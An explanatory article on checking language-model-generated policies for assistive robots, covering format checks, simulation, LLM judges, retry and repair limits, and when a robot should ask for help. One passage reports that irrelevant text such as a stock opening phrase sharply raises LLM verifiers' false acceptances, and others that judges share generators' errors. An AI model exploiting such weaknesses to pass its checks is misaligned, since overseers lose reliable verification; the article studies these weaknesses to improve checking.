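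Detailed simulation can reveal hazards that don't show in a written plan. In simulation, Zhan and colleagues found a phone placed in a sink and a lit candle moved close to toilet paper. With safety rules in its instructions, GPT-5 produced safe plans 73.9% of the time, but only 10.3% of its simulated runs were free of violations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the simulated runs used different tasks, which the researchers had chosen for their physical hazards.

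The man's rule would probably pass all five critics, because a robot can approach his left side slowly, without hitting anything, and hold the mug still. To catch the fault, the simulation would need a virtual user with his reach and his tendency to miss things on the left, and a success test that requires that user to take the mug rather than just checking that it has arrived beside him.

### LLM judges

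An LLM judge can apply criteria that are hard to turn into code, such as "suits this user's abilities", but it offers no guarantee. It also can't detect a conflict with information it doesn't have, so if it receives only the man's tree, it can't determine that left is wrong.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much having the source material helps judges find errors in text. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. On one benchmark, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, yet the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it. The most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98%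 of the judge's ability to find errors. For the man, a few lines about his arm and his request might be enough.

Feedback from a judge that hasn't seen the task can make a model's answers worse. In a test of instruction following by Kumar and colleagues, a model met 84% of the requirements before revising its answers with such feedback and 70% afterward. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%. A developer who sends a form-only judge's comments back to the policy generator should therefore check that the revised rules still fit the user.

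Judges also make mistakes when they have what they need. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews studies of automated verifiers, mostly for problems with known answers. On one set of maths problems, an LLM verifier had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%. Model-based verifiers tend towards false acceptance, but one specialised model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Irrelevant text, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Robot policies differ from the material in these studies, so the figures don't predict how often a judge would pass a bad policy, but they do show why a developer needs to measure false acceptances and false rejections separately. Judges of robot videos make similar mistakes. Wan and colleagues cite a study in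 which leading models called a failed attempt to open a drawer a success.

### When the generator and the judge share a blind spot

A second model adds protection only if it catches mistakes that the first one makes. Suppose the man's record says "right-hemisphere stroke", and the first model concludes that the right side of his body is weak. A stroke usually weakens the side of the body opposite the damaged hemisphere, so his left side is probably the weak one. If the second model has the full record but makes the same mistake, it will approve a policy that treats his left side as the stronger one.

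Language models make the same errors more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. A model judging another model's answer marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

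More recent judges show the same pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with Jev, a much cheaper classifier, on material that people had already rated. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More capable models from the same companies repeated the errors too. On graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. Some of this shared disagreement with the human ratings may reflect noisy ratings or unwritten conventions that the raters followed. That explanation wouldn't help a disabled user whose needs are also missing from the written criteria.

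It is still sensible to choose a judge from another developer, as the Pittsburgh researchers did. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves and their own model family. More wrong answers got through when the solver and the verifier were more alike. Using another developer's model reduces this risk but probably won't remove it, because models from different companies also share errors.

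*Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a way to measure how often models accept wrong answers, using questions about medical images. Each model judges only wrong answers, so every acceptance is a mistake, and the prompt doesn't reveal which model wrote the answer. The analysis separates models that often accept errors from any model from those that are especially likely to accept their own. A robot developer could run the same test with well-formed policies that therapists have already identified as unsuitable.

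### How the checks compare

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it would need to catch the man's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Format and allowed values | The rule is complete and uses permitted settings | A record of his weaker side and a fixed rule that uses it |
| Formal verification | The policy obeys the written rules wherever the assumptions hold | A correct rule about handovers, his weaker side, and which way he is facing |
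| Simulation or motion trace | The robot stayed within the limits in the runs tested | A virtual user with his abilities, and a test that he can take the object |
| LLM judge | The judge reported no breach of its criteria | His request or profile, a criterion about suitability, and a correct reading of both |

Wan and colleagues compare verifiers by availability (how little effort their verdicts take, and how early and often they can be obtained) and credibility (how well a high score reflects success at the actual task). Across their survey, credibility falls as availability rises. Human judgement takes a lot of effort but is closest to the task's purpose. Rules and formal tools are easy to run once the robot has the information they need. They can give strong guarantees, but only where their criteria and assumptions match the task. A trained model can easily score almost anything, but its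 reliability depends on how well it handles cases unlike its training data.

In the man's case, a caregiver who watched one handover would probably spot the problem, but the format check, which takes a fraction of a second, would miss it.

### The argument over strict checks of form

Strict structural checks are useful partly because they need very little computation, give the same result every time, and can identify the line that failed. A fixed checker also can't reproduce a language model's misconceptions about strokes, because it contains no claims about them. And it rules out some serious faults completely, such as a speed above the permitted maximum.

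A check of form can certify a harmful rule. The man's tree would get a perfect score, and a busy caregiver could easily assume from this that someone had considered his safety. A stricter pass mark wouldn't help, because the tree has no faults of form. It could even make matters worse if, among ten candidates, it rejected a safer but clumsily worded rule that sends the robot to his right and let a tidy one that sends it to his left go into use.

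I think the reply is right about what a pass means, but it isn't a reason to drop the checks.

Developers can label the result "well formed" instead of "safe", and they can change the form so that it exposes more faults. If every handover rule had to use "stronger side" or "weaker side" instead of "left" or "right", the man's rule would read "approach side = weaker". A fixed check could flag that, and so could a caregiver with no technical training. The robot would still need a correct record of which side is stronger.

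This works only for hazards that somebody has anticipated, and even those may not always need to be banned. A therapist might want the man to practise reaching with his weaker arm, using an empty plastic cup. A check that rejected every approach from the left would block that exercise. If the check flagged the approach instead, the therapist could confirm that it was intended.

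## How many failed attempts should there be before the system halts?

With each extra attempt, the language model may write a sound policy, but the verifier may also pass a flawed one. Raising the attempt limit therefore reduces halts but puts more flawed policies into use. The Pittsburgh system stops after ten candidates and FEAST after three re-prompts. The right limit depends on how often the model gets a request right, how often the verifier errs, and how similar successive failures are.

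### When each attempt is independent

The simplest case is a system that generates fresh candidates, each independent of the others, and uses the first one that passes. Three rates determine what happens:

- **q** is the chance that a candidate is sound, meaning that it is safe and does what the user asked.
- **f** is the false-acceptance rate, the share of flawed candidates that pass.
- **r** is the false-rejection rate, the share of sound candidates that fail.

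A candidate passes if it is sound and the verifier doesn't wrongly reject it, or if it is flawed and the verifier wrongly accepts it. The chance that any one candidate passes is therefore:

$$a = q(1-r) + (1-q)f$$

The system halts only if all N candidates fail:

$$P(\text{halt}) = (1-a)^N$$

Among the policies that pass, the flawed share is:

$$\frac{(1-q)f}{a}$$

The last formula does not contain N, so an accepted policy is just as likely to be flawed with a limit of ten attempts as with a limit of one. Extra attempts do make it more likely that some policy goes into use. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved an equivalent result for language models that generate many answers and submit one that a verifier accepts. The success rate rises with the number of answers, but only up to the share of accepted answers that are correct.

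The table shows two cases in which the verifier wrongly accepts 5% of flawed candidates and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. The model gets a request right one time in five (q = 0.2) in the first case and one time in fifty (q = 0.02) in the second. These inputs are illustrative, not measurements from a robot.

| Attempt limit | q = 0.2: halts | Sound policy in use | Flawed policy in use | q = 0.02: halts | Sound policy in use | Flawed policy in use |
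|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 46% | 45% | 9% | 81% | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 27% | 60% | 13% | 70% | 8% | 21% |
| 10 | 7% | 77% | 16% | 49% | 14% | 36% |

With q = 0.2, raising the limit from one attempt to ten cuts the halt rate from 77% to about 7%, and most of the users who would have faced a halt get a sound policy instead. But the share of users who get a flawed policy rises from 4% to about 16%. With q = 0.02, ten attempts still leave 49% of requests without a policy, and 36% end with a flawed one. The halt rate falls in both cases, so a developer who tracked only that rate would miss the increase in flawed policies.

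Some requests have no sound answer, such as a request to move an arm faster than its permitted top speed. In these cases q is zero, so any policy that passes the checks is flawed. With the same 5% false-acceptance rate, ten attempts at an impossible request have a 40% chance of putting a flawed policy into use.

Whether an attempt is worth making depends on how bad a flawed policy is. Suppose a halt counts as zero, a sound policy as a gain of 1 and a flawed policy as a loss of C. An attempt is worthwhile on average if:

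$$q(1-r) > C(1-q)f$$

With q = 0.2, this holds as long as a flawed policy does less than 4.75 times as much harm as a sound one does good. With q = 0.02, the harm must be less than about 0.39 times the good. The harm from a robot holding hot tea out to a man's weaker side probably exceeds the lower limit and may exceed the higher one.

The number of earlier failures does not appear in this condition either. If candidates were independent, an attempt worth making once would still be worth making after a hundred failures, and only limits on time and computing power would justify stopping. In practice, repeated failure suggests that the request is hard, so later attempts are less likely to succeed than earlier ones.

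### How hard requests change the result

Suppose half the requests are easy, with q = 0.38, and half are hard, with q = 0.02. The average is still 0.2, so a single attempt gives the same results as before. But after ten attempts, 25% of requests end in a halt instead of 7%, and 22% end with a flawed policy instead of 16%.

Most easy requests pass within the first few attempts, so the ones that reach later attempts are mostly hard. A policy that passes its checks on the first attempt has a 17% chance of being flawed, compared with 46% on the sixth attempt and 52% on the seventh. The system should stop after six failures if a flawed policy does as much harm as a sound one does good, and after one failure if the harm is four times as great.

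Real language models show this kind of clustering. Iyengar reports that one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved a set of mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. With the measured solve rates, the figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching models may not help much, since a second model tended to fail on the same problems.

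*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows mathematically that if some cases have no chance of a correct answer, no number of retries will eliminate all failures. Models can also repeat a specific mistake. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a mathematics model that consistently made an unjustified unit conversion when a problem contained the value "cup of water = 1". Similarly, a model that misreads "right-hemisphere stroke" as weakness on the right may do so in all ten candidates.

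The verifier's errors cluster too. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Taking a majority vote of more judges can even make accepted answers less reliable if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. The judges met that condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

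### Evidence from resampling with imperfect checks

The best-known study of repeated attempts with an imperfect verifier is *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). Language models wrote at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. The problems' original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests then showed which accepted programs were correct.

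The researchers scored accepting a correct program as 1 and accepting no program as 0, and gave a false acceptance a penalty between 0 and 8. They then calculated the average score for every attempt limit up to 200. Even assuming free computing, the best limit was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

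The false-acceptance rate rose with the number of attempts because the tasks fell mostly into two groups, easy and hard. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this using figures from one language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Llama has an 87% chance of solving an easy task and a 13% chance of solving a hard one, and the verifier wrongly accepts a quarter of flawed programs. With these figures, a program accepted on the first attempt has about a 16% chance of being wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third.

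Weaker models also produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts would still be less accurate than a much better model with one attempt. If most of a robot's requests take several attempts, a better generator may help more than a higher limit.

These figures don't transfer directly to robots. The false-acceptance rate rose steeply for some models and slowly for others, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. They also assumed that their verifier never rejected a correct program, which an LLM judge can't guarantee. But the basic limit also applies outside programming. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people examine solutions that reached the right final answer. Some contained faulty reasoning, and generating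 more solutions to choose from did not significantly reduce the problem.

### Repairing a candidate instead of starting again

In a repair loop, the model receives its failed candidate and the reason for the failure, then attempts a correction. Each repair depends on the previous attempt, so the formulas for independent candidates don't apply. If the rule for the woman's robot gives no speed for an empty gripper, a message naming the missing value may be enough for the model to fix the rule on the next attempt, whereas a fresh candidate might leave out the same value.

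*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each repair attempt helps in software tasks. It tested four existing repair tools and a basic chat loop with three low-cost models on writing code, writing tests and translating code between languages. Each task allowed up to ten repairs. The first three or four produced most of the gains, and improvements fell to near zero shortly after the fifth to seventh.

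The speed of this decline varied by tool. In the basic chat loop, the second repair raised the number of completed tasks by 92%, the fourth by 13% and the eighth by 1.5%. For OpenCodeInterpreter, a code-writing tool, the first repair added 4.6% and every later one less than 1%. But when the researchers left the tests out of that tool's first prompt, the first repair increased completions almost tenfold, because the model then received information about how its program had failed. The next repair added only 11%.

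Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the feedback and the loop's design affect repair more than the choice of model does. For a robot, this suggests that the limit on failed attempts should depend on whether the model is still receiving new information. A message such as "no speed set when the gripper is empty" is useful the first time but probably not the fourth.

The study supports three or four repairs as a starting point, but not as a safety limit. It used inexpensive models, did not repeat every run, and relied on automated checks to decide whether a task was complete. Its curves show when acceptances level off, but repairs may start doing harm at a different point.

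Instead of repairing a failed program repeatedly, a system can discard it and start again. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) tests 18 models on HumanEval and finds that debugging typically becomes exponentially less effective over successive attempts. Starting again at a calculated point improved final accuracy without using more computation.

Retries may help less than expected because failed attempts left in the conversation mislead the model. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this effect and applies it to a coding system that fixed 76.1% of software faults on the first try. If the attempts had been independent, the system would have fixed 98.6% within three tries, but it fixed 81.2%. Yang attributes the gap to the earlier failures in the conversation and recommends clearing them before each retry.

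The data don't establish that cause. Yang chose the model's one unknown value to match the 81.2% figure, so the close fit doesn't test the explanation. A different coding system that started afresh each time fell short by even more, fixing 49.5% of faults in five tries when independent tries would be expected to fix 86.7%. Yang attributes that gap to some faults being harder than others, which could also explain much of the first gap. Clearing the conversation takes little effort and may help, but it doesn't address failures caused by the difficulty of the request.

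### When repair does damage

A repair can also break something that worked. The verifier may reject a sound policy, and the model may then "correct" it into a flawed one that passes. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe when this risk outweighs the benefit. Let b be the chance that the current candidate is sound, α the chance that a repair fixes a flawed candidate, and β the chance that a repair damages a sound one. The expected change in soundness from one more repair is:

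$$G = (1-b)\alpha - b\beta$$

The first term is the benefit of fixing a flawed candidate, and the second is the loss from damaging a sound one. They balance at:

$$b^* = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Below this boundary, another repair helps on average. Above it, another repair does more harm than good.

The boundary, b*, varies widely. In a favourable test on school mathematics problems, a repair fixed 42.3% of wrong answers and damaged 2% of correct ones. This put b* at 0.954, so repair was worthwhile unless the answer was already about 95% likely to be correct. In a stress test, repairs fixed 32% of wrong answers but damaged 78.6% of correct ones, and b* fell to 0.289.

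In the stress test, the repairing model received a copy of the problem with a number or condition changed, while the verifier had the original. In one example, a charge that applied every 10 minutes became a charge every 17 minutes. The first answer, $75, was correct but received only four of the verifier's eight votes. The repair changed it to $40, which was right for the altered problem but wrong for the original, and the verifier gave it six votes. Something similar could happen if a model repaired a robot's policy to match a misheard request, like the one in the FEAST trial.

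Five forced repairs cut the share of correct answers in the stress test from 70.0% to 11.6%. A rule that estimated b and stopped at the boundary achieved 72.2%, with an average of 0.72 repairs per problem. That is 60.6 percentage points more than the fixed schedule, but the fixed schedule kept repairing answers even after the verifier had accepted them. A loop that stops as soon as most of the eight votes are favourable is a more realistic comparison, and it achieved 69.0%. The rule that estimated b was also not reliably better than making no repairs.

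In the favourable test, five repairs raised the share of correct answers from 74.0% to 87.5%, while the early-stopping rule reached 84.5%. A fixed limit of five was slightly better than early stopping in this test but far worse in the stress test. The stress test was deliberately harsh, so it doesn't show how often repairs would damage robot policies. But five forced repairs also cut the share of correct answers from 79.8% to 15.0% on a set of harder mathematics problems, so a developer can't assume that repairs are harmless.

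New candidates carry less of this risk because they leave the earlier ones intact. In another test, Wu and colleagues introduced altered problems from the third repair onwards. Accuracy rose to 87% after two repairs and fell to 12% after six. In a comparison run with independent attempts, accuracy stayed between 47% and 85%.

### Stopping is different from handing over

When the early-stopping system from Wu and colleagues stops repairing, it submits its current answer. In the stress test, it could submit an answer with only a 30% chance of being correct, because another repair would probably make matters worse. This would be a poor rule for a robot near somebody's face, though it makes sense in a mathematics test, where a blank answer scores no better than a wrong one.

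A halting system has the further option of passing the case to a person, so it needs a separate threshold for using a policy. With the same values as before, using the candidate is better than halting if the expected gain, b, exceeds the expected loss, (1 − b)C. That means:

$$b > \frac{C}{1+C}$$

If a flawed policy does four times as much harm as a sound one does good, b must exceed 0.8 before the system uses the policy. Suppose the system estimates a 50% chance that the woman's new speed rule is sound, which is too low to put the rule into use. If repairs turn out as they did in the favourable test, the system should try another repair. If they turn out as they did in the stress test, it should generate a new candidate or halt.

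These thresholds depend on estimates that may be wrong. The estimates of α and β came from up to 300 labelled pairs of answers before and after repair. The verifier's error rates were estimated from repeated votes without labels, a method that failed for a verifier that could barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. With that verifier, early stopping produced 22.3% correct answers, compared with 80.3% without any repairs. A simpler fallback, which kept the current answer unless a new one received at least five more of the eight votes, achieved 79.3%. A robot could similarly keep a policy that already works for its user unless the evidence for a new one is clearly stronger.

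### Strict and lenient pass marks

The best limit on attempts depends on the verifier's pass mark. A stricter mark usually lowers the rate of false acceptances and raises the rate of false rejections. Extra attempts can make up for false rejections but can't undo a false acceptance.

The following example again uses ten independent candidates and q = 0.2, with invented error rates for the two marks:

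| Pass mark | False acceptances (f) | False rejections (r) | Halts | Sound policy in use | Flawed policy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 40% | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Lenient | 10% | 2% | 4% | 68% | 28% |

The strict mark rejects 40% of sound candidates, yet slightly more users end up with a sound policy than under the lenient mark. The main difference is that the system halts for many users who would have received a flawed policy under the lenient mark. For a physically assistive robot, halting is usually a better error than delivering a flawed policy, provided that the user has a safe way to carry on and someone reviews the case.

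Allowing ten attempts with a strict pass mark works only under two conditions. First, false rejections must be fairly independent of one another. Otherwise, ten attempts won't help and the strict mark will cause a needless halt. Second, the verifier must be able to detect the flaw that matters. A verifier that judges only a rule's form can't detect that the rule sends the robot to a man's weaker side.

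Strict checks can also make results worse in a repair loop, because each false rejection triggers a rewrite that may break a correct candidate. In the stress test by Wu and colleagues, requiring at least 85% of the verifier's votes led to an average of 1.92 repairs and 56.2% correct answers, compared with 0.92 repairs and 69.0% for a simple majority. A system with a strict threshold should therefore keep earlier candidates and consider new ones instead of repeatedly rewriting the same policy.

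Measured error rates for LLM judges can be much higher than the 5% in the first table. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested judges on mathematical solutions already known to be correct or flawed. They asked GPT-5 mini for several verdicts on each solution and used the share of rejections as a score. On one set of competition problems, the judge caught only 28.5% of the flawed solutions when no false rejections were allowed, 58.1% when up to 5% were allowed, and 75.4% when up to 10% were allowed.

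At the middle setting, about 42% of flawed solutions passed. If a robot's judge accepted flawed policies at that rate, with r = 0.05 and q = 0.2, around 64% of accepted policies would be flawed, compared with 17% in the first example. The researchers deliberately used relatively weak models, and mathematical proofs differ from robot policies, so this is a reason not to assume low error rates rather than an estimate for robots.

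Moving the pass mark reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Nie and colleagues reduced both by splitting the check into two steps. The first step looks for possible errors in the solution, and the second decides whether each one is real and serious. With false rejections limited to 5%, this caught 82.9% of the flawed solutions instead of 58.1%. For a robot, the first step might suggest that the handover is on the user's weaker side, and the second would check this against the user's record.

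The method was designed for research in which an expert reviews every solution that passes, so a false acceptance wastes the expert's time. A robot policy, however, goes straight into use once it passes. The same judge may therefore need a stricter pass mark for a robot than for a research assistant.

### Different limits for different failures

Setting the same attempt limit for every failure ignores the fact that some failures are easy to repair and others will never go away. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes software for managing a robot's tasks that instead sorts failures by type and gives each type its own sequence of responses. If the robot can't find its target, it looks again, then changes its viewpoint. If it makes no progress, it replans its route, then tries a different skill. If an action is unsafe, it stops safely and hands over to a person.

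Each kind of response has its own limit on attempts, and an overall limit covers all of them. Without the overall limit, a robot could use up one set of attempts after another and never ask for help. The software also records what it has tried, so it can block repeats of a failed action unless there is new evidence. For example, moving the camera might justify a second attempt to find a cup.

RegenHarness ran on a four-legged robot that inspected a storage area, not on an assistive robot. The paper doesn't compare its limits with a single fixed one, so the evidence for the approach is its logic rather than a measured benefit. Applied to policy generation, the same idea might look like this:

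| Reason for failure | Next step | When to halt |
|---|---|---|
| A value is missing or has the wrong format | Send the exact error to the model for repair | The same error returns after a repair, or three repairs fail |
| A fact about the user is missing, such as which arm is weaker | Ask the user or caregiver | Nobody can supply the fact |
| The request exceeds a safety limit | Explain the limit and offer the nearest permitted setting | At once if the user declines, with no automatic retries |
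| Fresh candidates keep failing for the same reason | Check whether the request or the verifier is at fault | After two or three similar failures |

These limits are suggestions, and a developer would need to test them. With them, the woman whose robot has no speed set for an empty gripper would not have to wait through ten candidate policies with the same fault. They would also stop the system from repeatedly attempting an impossible request, for which any policy that passes the checks must be wrong.

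Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, gives a mathematical argument for varying the limit. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the check is perfect, the value of adding one more attempt to a limit of k is:

$$p(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first k attempts fail and the next one succeeds is p(1 − p)^k. For k = 10, this chance is highest when p is about 9%. An easy request will almost certainly have succeeded within ten attempts, and a hopeless one will probably fail again. Yet in at least 13 of the 221 papers Bae surveyed, the hardest problems get the most attempts.

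It is hard to tell which requests are hopeless. In one of Bae's tests, using records of how often a related model had solved the same problems raised the share solved from 14% to 27% on the hardest set, with the same total number of attempts. Without such records, none of the methods did better than trying each unsolved problem in turn. The gain from using records nearly disappeared when the verifier wrongly accepted 5% of failed attempts. A robot company could record which kinds of request usually fail, but those records would help little in setting limits if the verifier often passed flawed policies.

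A developer can choose the limit more directly by running a small trial with known answers. Iyengar predicted the best combination of models, attempts and checks from samples that people or reliable tests had already labelled as correct or incorrect. On new tasks, the chosen combinations came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. For a robot, therapists and users could label several policies for each common type of request, including requests that the robot should refuse. The developer could then compare how many halts and flawed policies each attempt limit would produce, giving extra weight to flaws that could hurt someone.

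## When should a robot ask for help during a task?

A robot should ask for help when the harm an answer is likely to prevent outweighs the disruption of asking. Each question during a task interrupts a person who may be eating, talking or waiting for a drink, whereas a system can reject ten candidate policies before use without disturbing anyone.

The robot helping the man with the weak left arm is about to hand him a mug of hot tea and may have chosen the wrong side. It can either go ahead or stop and ask him to confirm.

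### Weighing a question against a mistake

The engineer C. K. Chow gave the classic answer in 1970, for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. Chow's machine has a *reject option*, which lets it leave a character for a person to classify. If a correct answer carries no penalty, the machine should reject whenever its chance of error exceeds the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error.

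A robot's rule also has to allow for mistakes by the person who answers. It needs four quantities:

- **p** is the chance that the robot's intended action is wrong.
- **L** is the harm if it carries out a wrong action.
- **c** is the cost of asking.
- **e** is the chance that the person misses the error when asked.

If the robot acts without asking, the expected cost is pL. If it asks, it pays c for certain, and the harm still happens when the action is wrong and the person misses it, so the expected cost is c + peL. Asking is cheaper when:

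$$p > \frac{c}{L(1-e)}$$

Suppose a scald is 50 times as bad as an interruption, with L = 100 and c = 2, and the man misses 30% of errors, so e = 0.3. The robot should ask when its chance of error is above 2/(100 × 0.7), or about 2.9%, which means asking even when it is 97% likely to be right. At a 5% chance of error, the expected harm is 5 if it acts and 3.5 if it asks. At 1%, the figures are 1 and 2.3, so it should hand over the tea without asking.

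The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the robot might only drop a grape and L is 5, it should ask only when the chance of error exceeds 57%. The threshold also rises as the person becomes less able to spot the problem. People do miss faults when they check automated work. If the man missed 90% of them, perhaps because the mug was on the side he tends not to notice, the threshold for the tea would rise from 2.9% to 20%. If he can't answer the question, asking isn't worthwhile, however dangerous the action, and the robot needs another way to make the action safe.

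*Learning to defer* builds on this idea. A system learns from data which cases to handle itself and which to hand to an expert, instead of applying one threshold to the machine's uncertainty. The man can say at once which mug is his, but he may not be able to tell whether its lid is tight, so it is more useful to ask him about the mug's owner than about the lid. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) point out in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, a study of robot-assisted feeding, that many such methods assume every question burdens the person equally. The tenth question in a meal may well be more tiring than the first.

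### Where the chance of error comes from

The formula needs an accurate value for p, and a language model's stated confidence can be a poor estimate of it. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) tested six fairly small open models that take in both images and text. They showed each model a simulated robot arm failing at a task, and the model had to either name the cause, which would trigger the wrong repair if the diagnosis was wrong, or ask a person.

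The researchers assigned penalties, in units of one retry, of 1 for the right repair, 11 in total for a wrong one and 3 for a question. A scripted stand-in for the person gave the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. With these figures, the robot should ask if its diagnosis has more than a 41% chance of being wrong. If the penalty for a question is 1, that threshold falls to 18%. At a penalty of 6 it rises to 76%, and at 10 asking is never worthwhile.

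None of the models adjusted to the stated cost of asking in this way. At every cost, three models always asked and another asked in 19% to 29% of cases. The models' confidence ratings didn't help in deciding when to ask either. One model gave a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every dropped object, and another gave 100 even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause. Pathak and Krishna recommend instead using accuracy measured on test cases with known causes. That is sounder, but it gives only one figure for each type of failure, so the robot will either always or never ask about dropped objects.

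Asking still helped. Four of the models did no better on their own than a program that always guessed the most common cause, but they identified the right cause 70% to 81% of the time when they asked. However, the scripted replies used the same words as the models' list of options. When the reply was closer to ordinary speech, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%. For a real user, e should therefore include the chance that the robot misunderstands a correct answer.

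Sometimes the robot can use its own sensors instead of asking for help. The best classifier using camera images correctly identified why an object had slipped in 55% of cases, while a classifier using the robot's force readings was right in 99%. Four of the six models also did better than always guessing the most common cause once they received those readings as a few lines of text. The man's robot might be able to tell from the mug's weight whether it is full, so it wouldn't have to ask him.

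A robot also can't ask for help with a failure it hasn't detected. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a robot collecting rubbish on its own sometimes kept searching for an object without noticing that it had dropped it. A version that asked for help when it recognised a failure made more progress, and on the easiest level its results were close to those of a remote-controlled robot.

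### Setting a target error rate

A developer can set a limit on how often the robot may be wrong instead of estimating harm. The statistical method *conformal prediction* uses past cases with known answers to turn that limit into a cut-off score. The robot discards options that score below the cut-off and asks for help if more than one remains.

Suppose the man's robot has records of 19 past requests and the right action for each. For every request, a language model gave each possible action a probability. The developer takes the probability that the model gave to the right action and subtracts it from 1. The result is a *nonconformity score*, which is high when the model thought the right action unlikely. The developer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks one by its rank. For N past cases and an error target ε, the rank is:

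$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

The brackets mean "round up to a whole number". For 19 cases and a 10% target, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the 18th score is the cut-off. If that score is 0.80, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.20.

Now the man asks for his tea. The model assigns a probability of 55% to the travel cup, 30% to the china mug and 15% to everything else. Two actions pass the cut-off, so the robot asks which one he wants. If the travel cup had been assigned 85%, only that action would have passed, and the robot would have fetched the cup without asking.

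The 10% target holds because, if the new request is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the cut-off, and in that case the right action is among those that remain. This is true even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the model often gives the right action a low probability, the cut-off loosens, so more actions remain and the robot asks for help more often.

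Stricter targets need more data. A 1% target needs at least 99 past cases, because with fewer, the rank that sets the cut-off is higher than the number of scores available. Small samples also make the cut-off unreliable. With 19 independent cases, there is about an 8% chance that the cut-off will keep the right action less than 80% of the time in future use, even though the method guarantees 90% on average.

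### KnowNo and its successors

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use conformal prediction to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help. In its system, KnowNo, the model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. It then discards the options that score below a cut-off set by conformal prediction. In one example, a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the options for both bowls remain, the robot asks which one the person means.

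The researchers calibrated it on 400 cases, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. They also loosened the cut-off, which keeps more options, to give the target a 99% chance of holding with that particular set of cases, not just on average over many possible sets.

In office kitchen tests with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% when the robot never asked for help. It needed help in 67% of trials, while a simpler method that added up the language model's raw probabilities needed help in 81% to reach the same success rate. With GPT-3.5 as the language model, which was biased towards the last options in the list, KnowNo still met the target but asked for help in 86% of trials.

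The robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks because the guarantee covers the choice of plan but not the robot's movements. KnowNo also assumes that the person always answers correctly (e = 0).

Tasks with several steps need a looser cut-off, because the right action has to pass it at every step. If each of ten steps had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole task would succeed only about 35% of the time. Ren and colleagues calibrated the cut-off on whole sequences, using the lowest probability the model gave the right action at any step in each sequence. In a food-sorting task with a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of trials but asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

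If conformal prediction discards the right action and leaves two wrong ones, the robot asks, and the person can notice that neither is right and stop it. If only one wrong action remains, the robot carries it out without asking. The error target counts both cases as failures, although the robot puts hot tea on the man's weaker side only in the second.

Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, extended the method to teams of robots, so that a person can see which robot needs help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to account for the method's cut-off, which leaves fewer options, so the robot asks fewer questions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists work that separates ambiguous requests from difficult ones.

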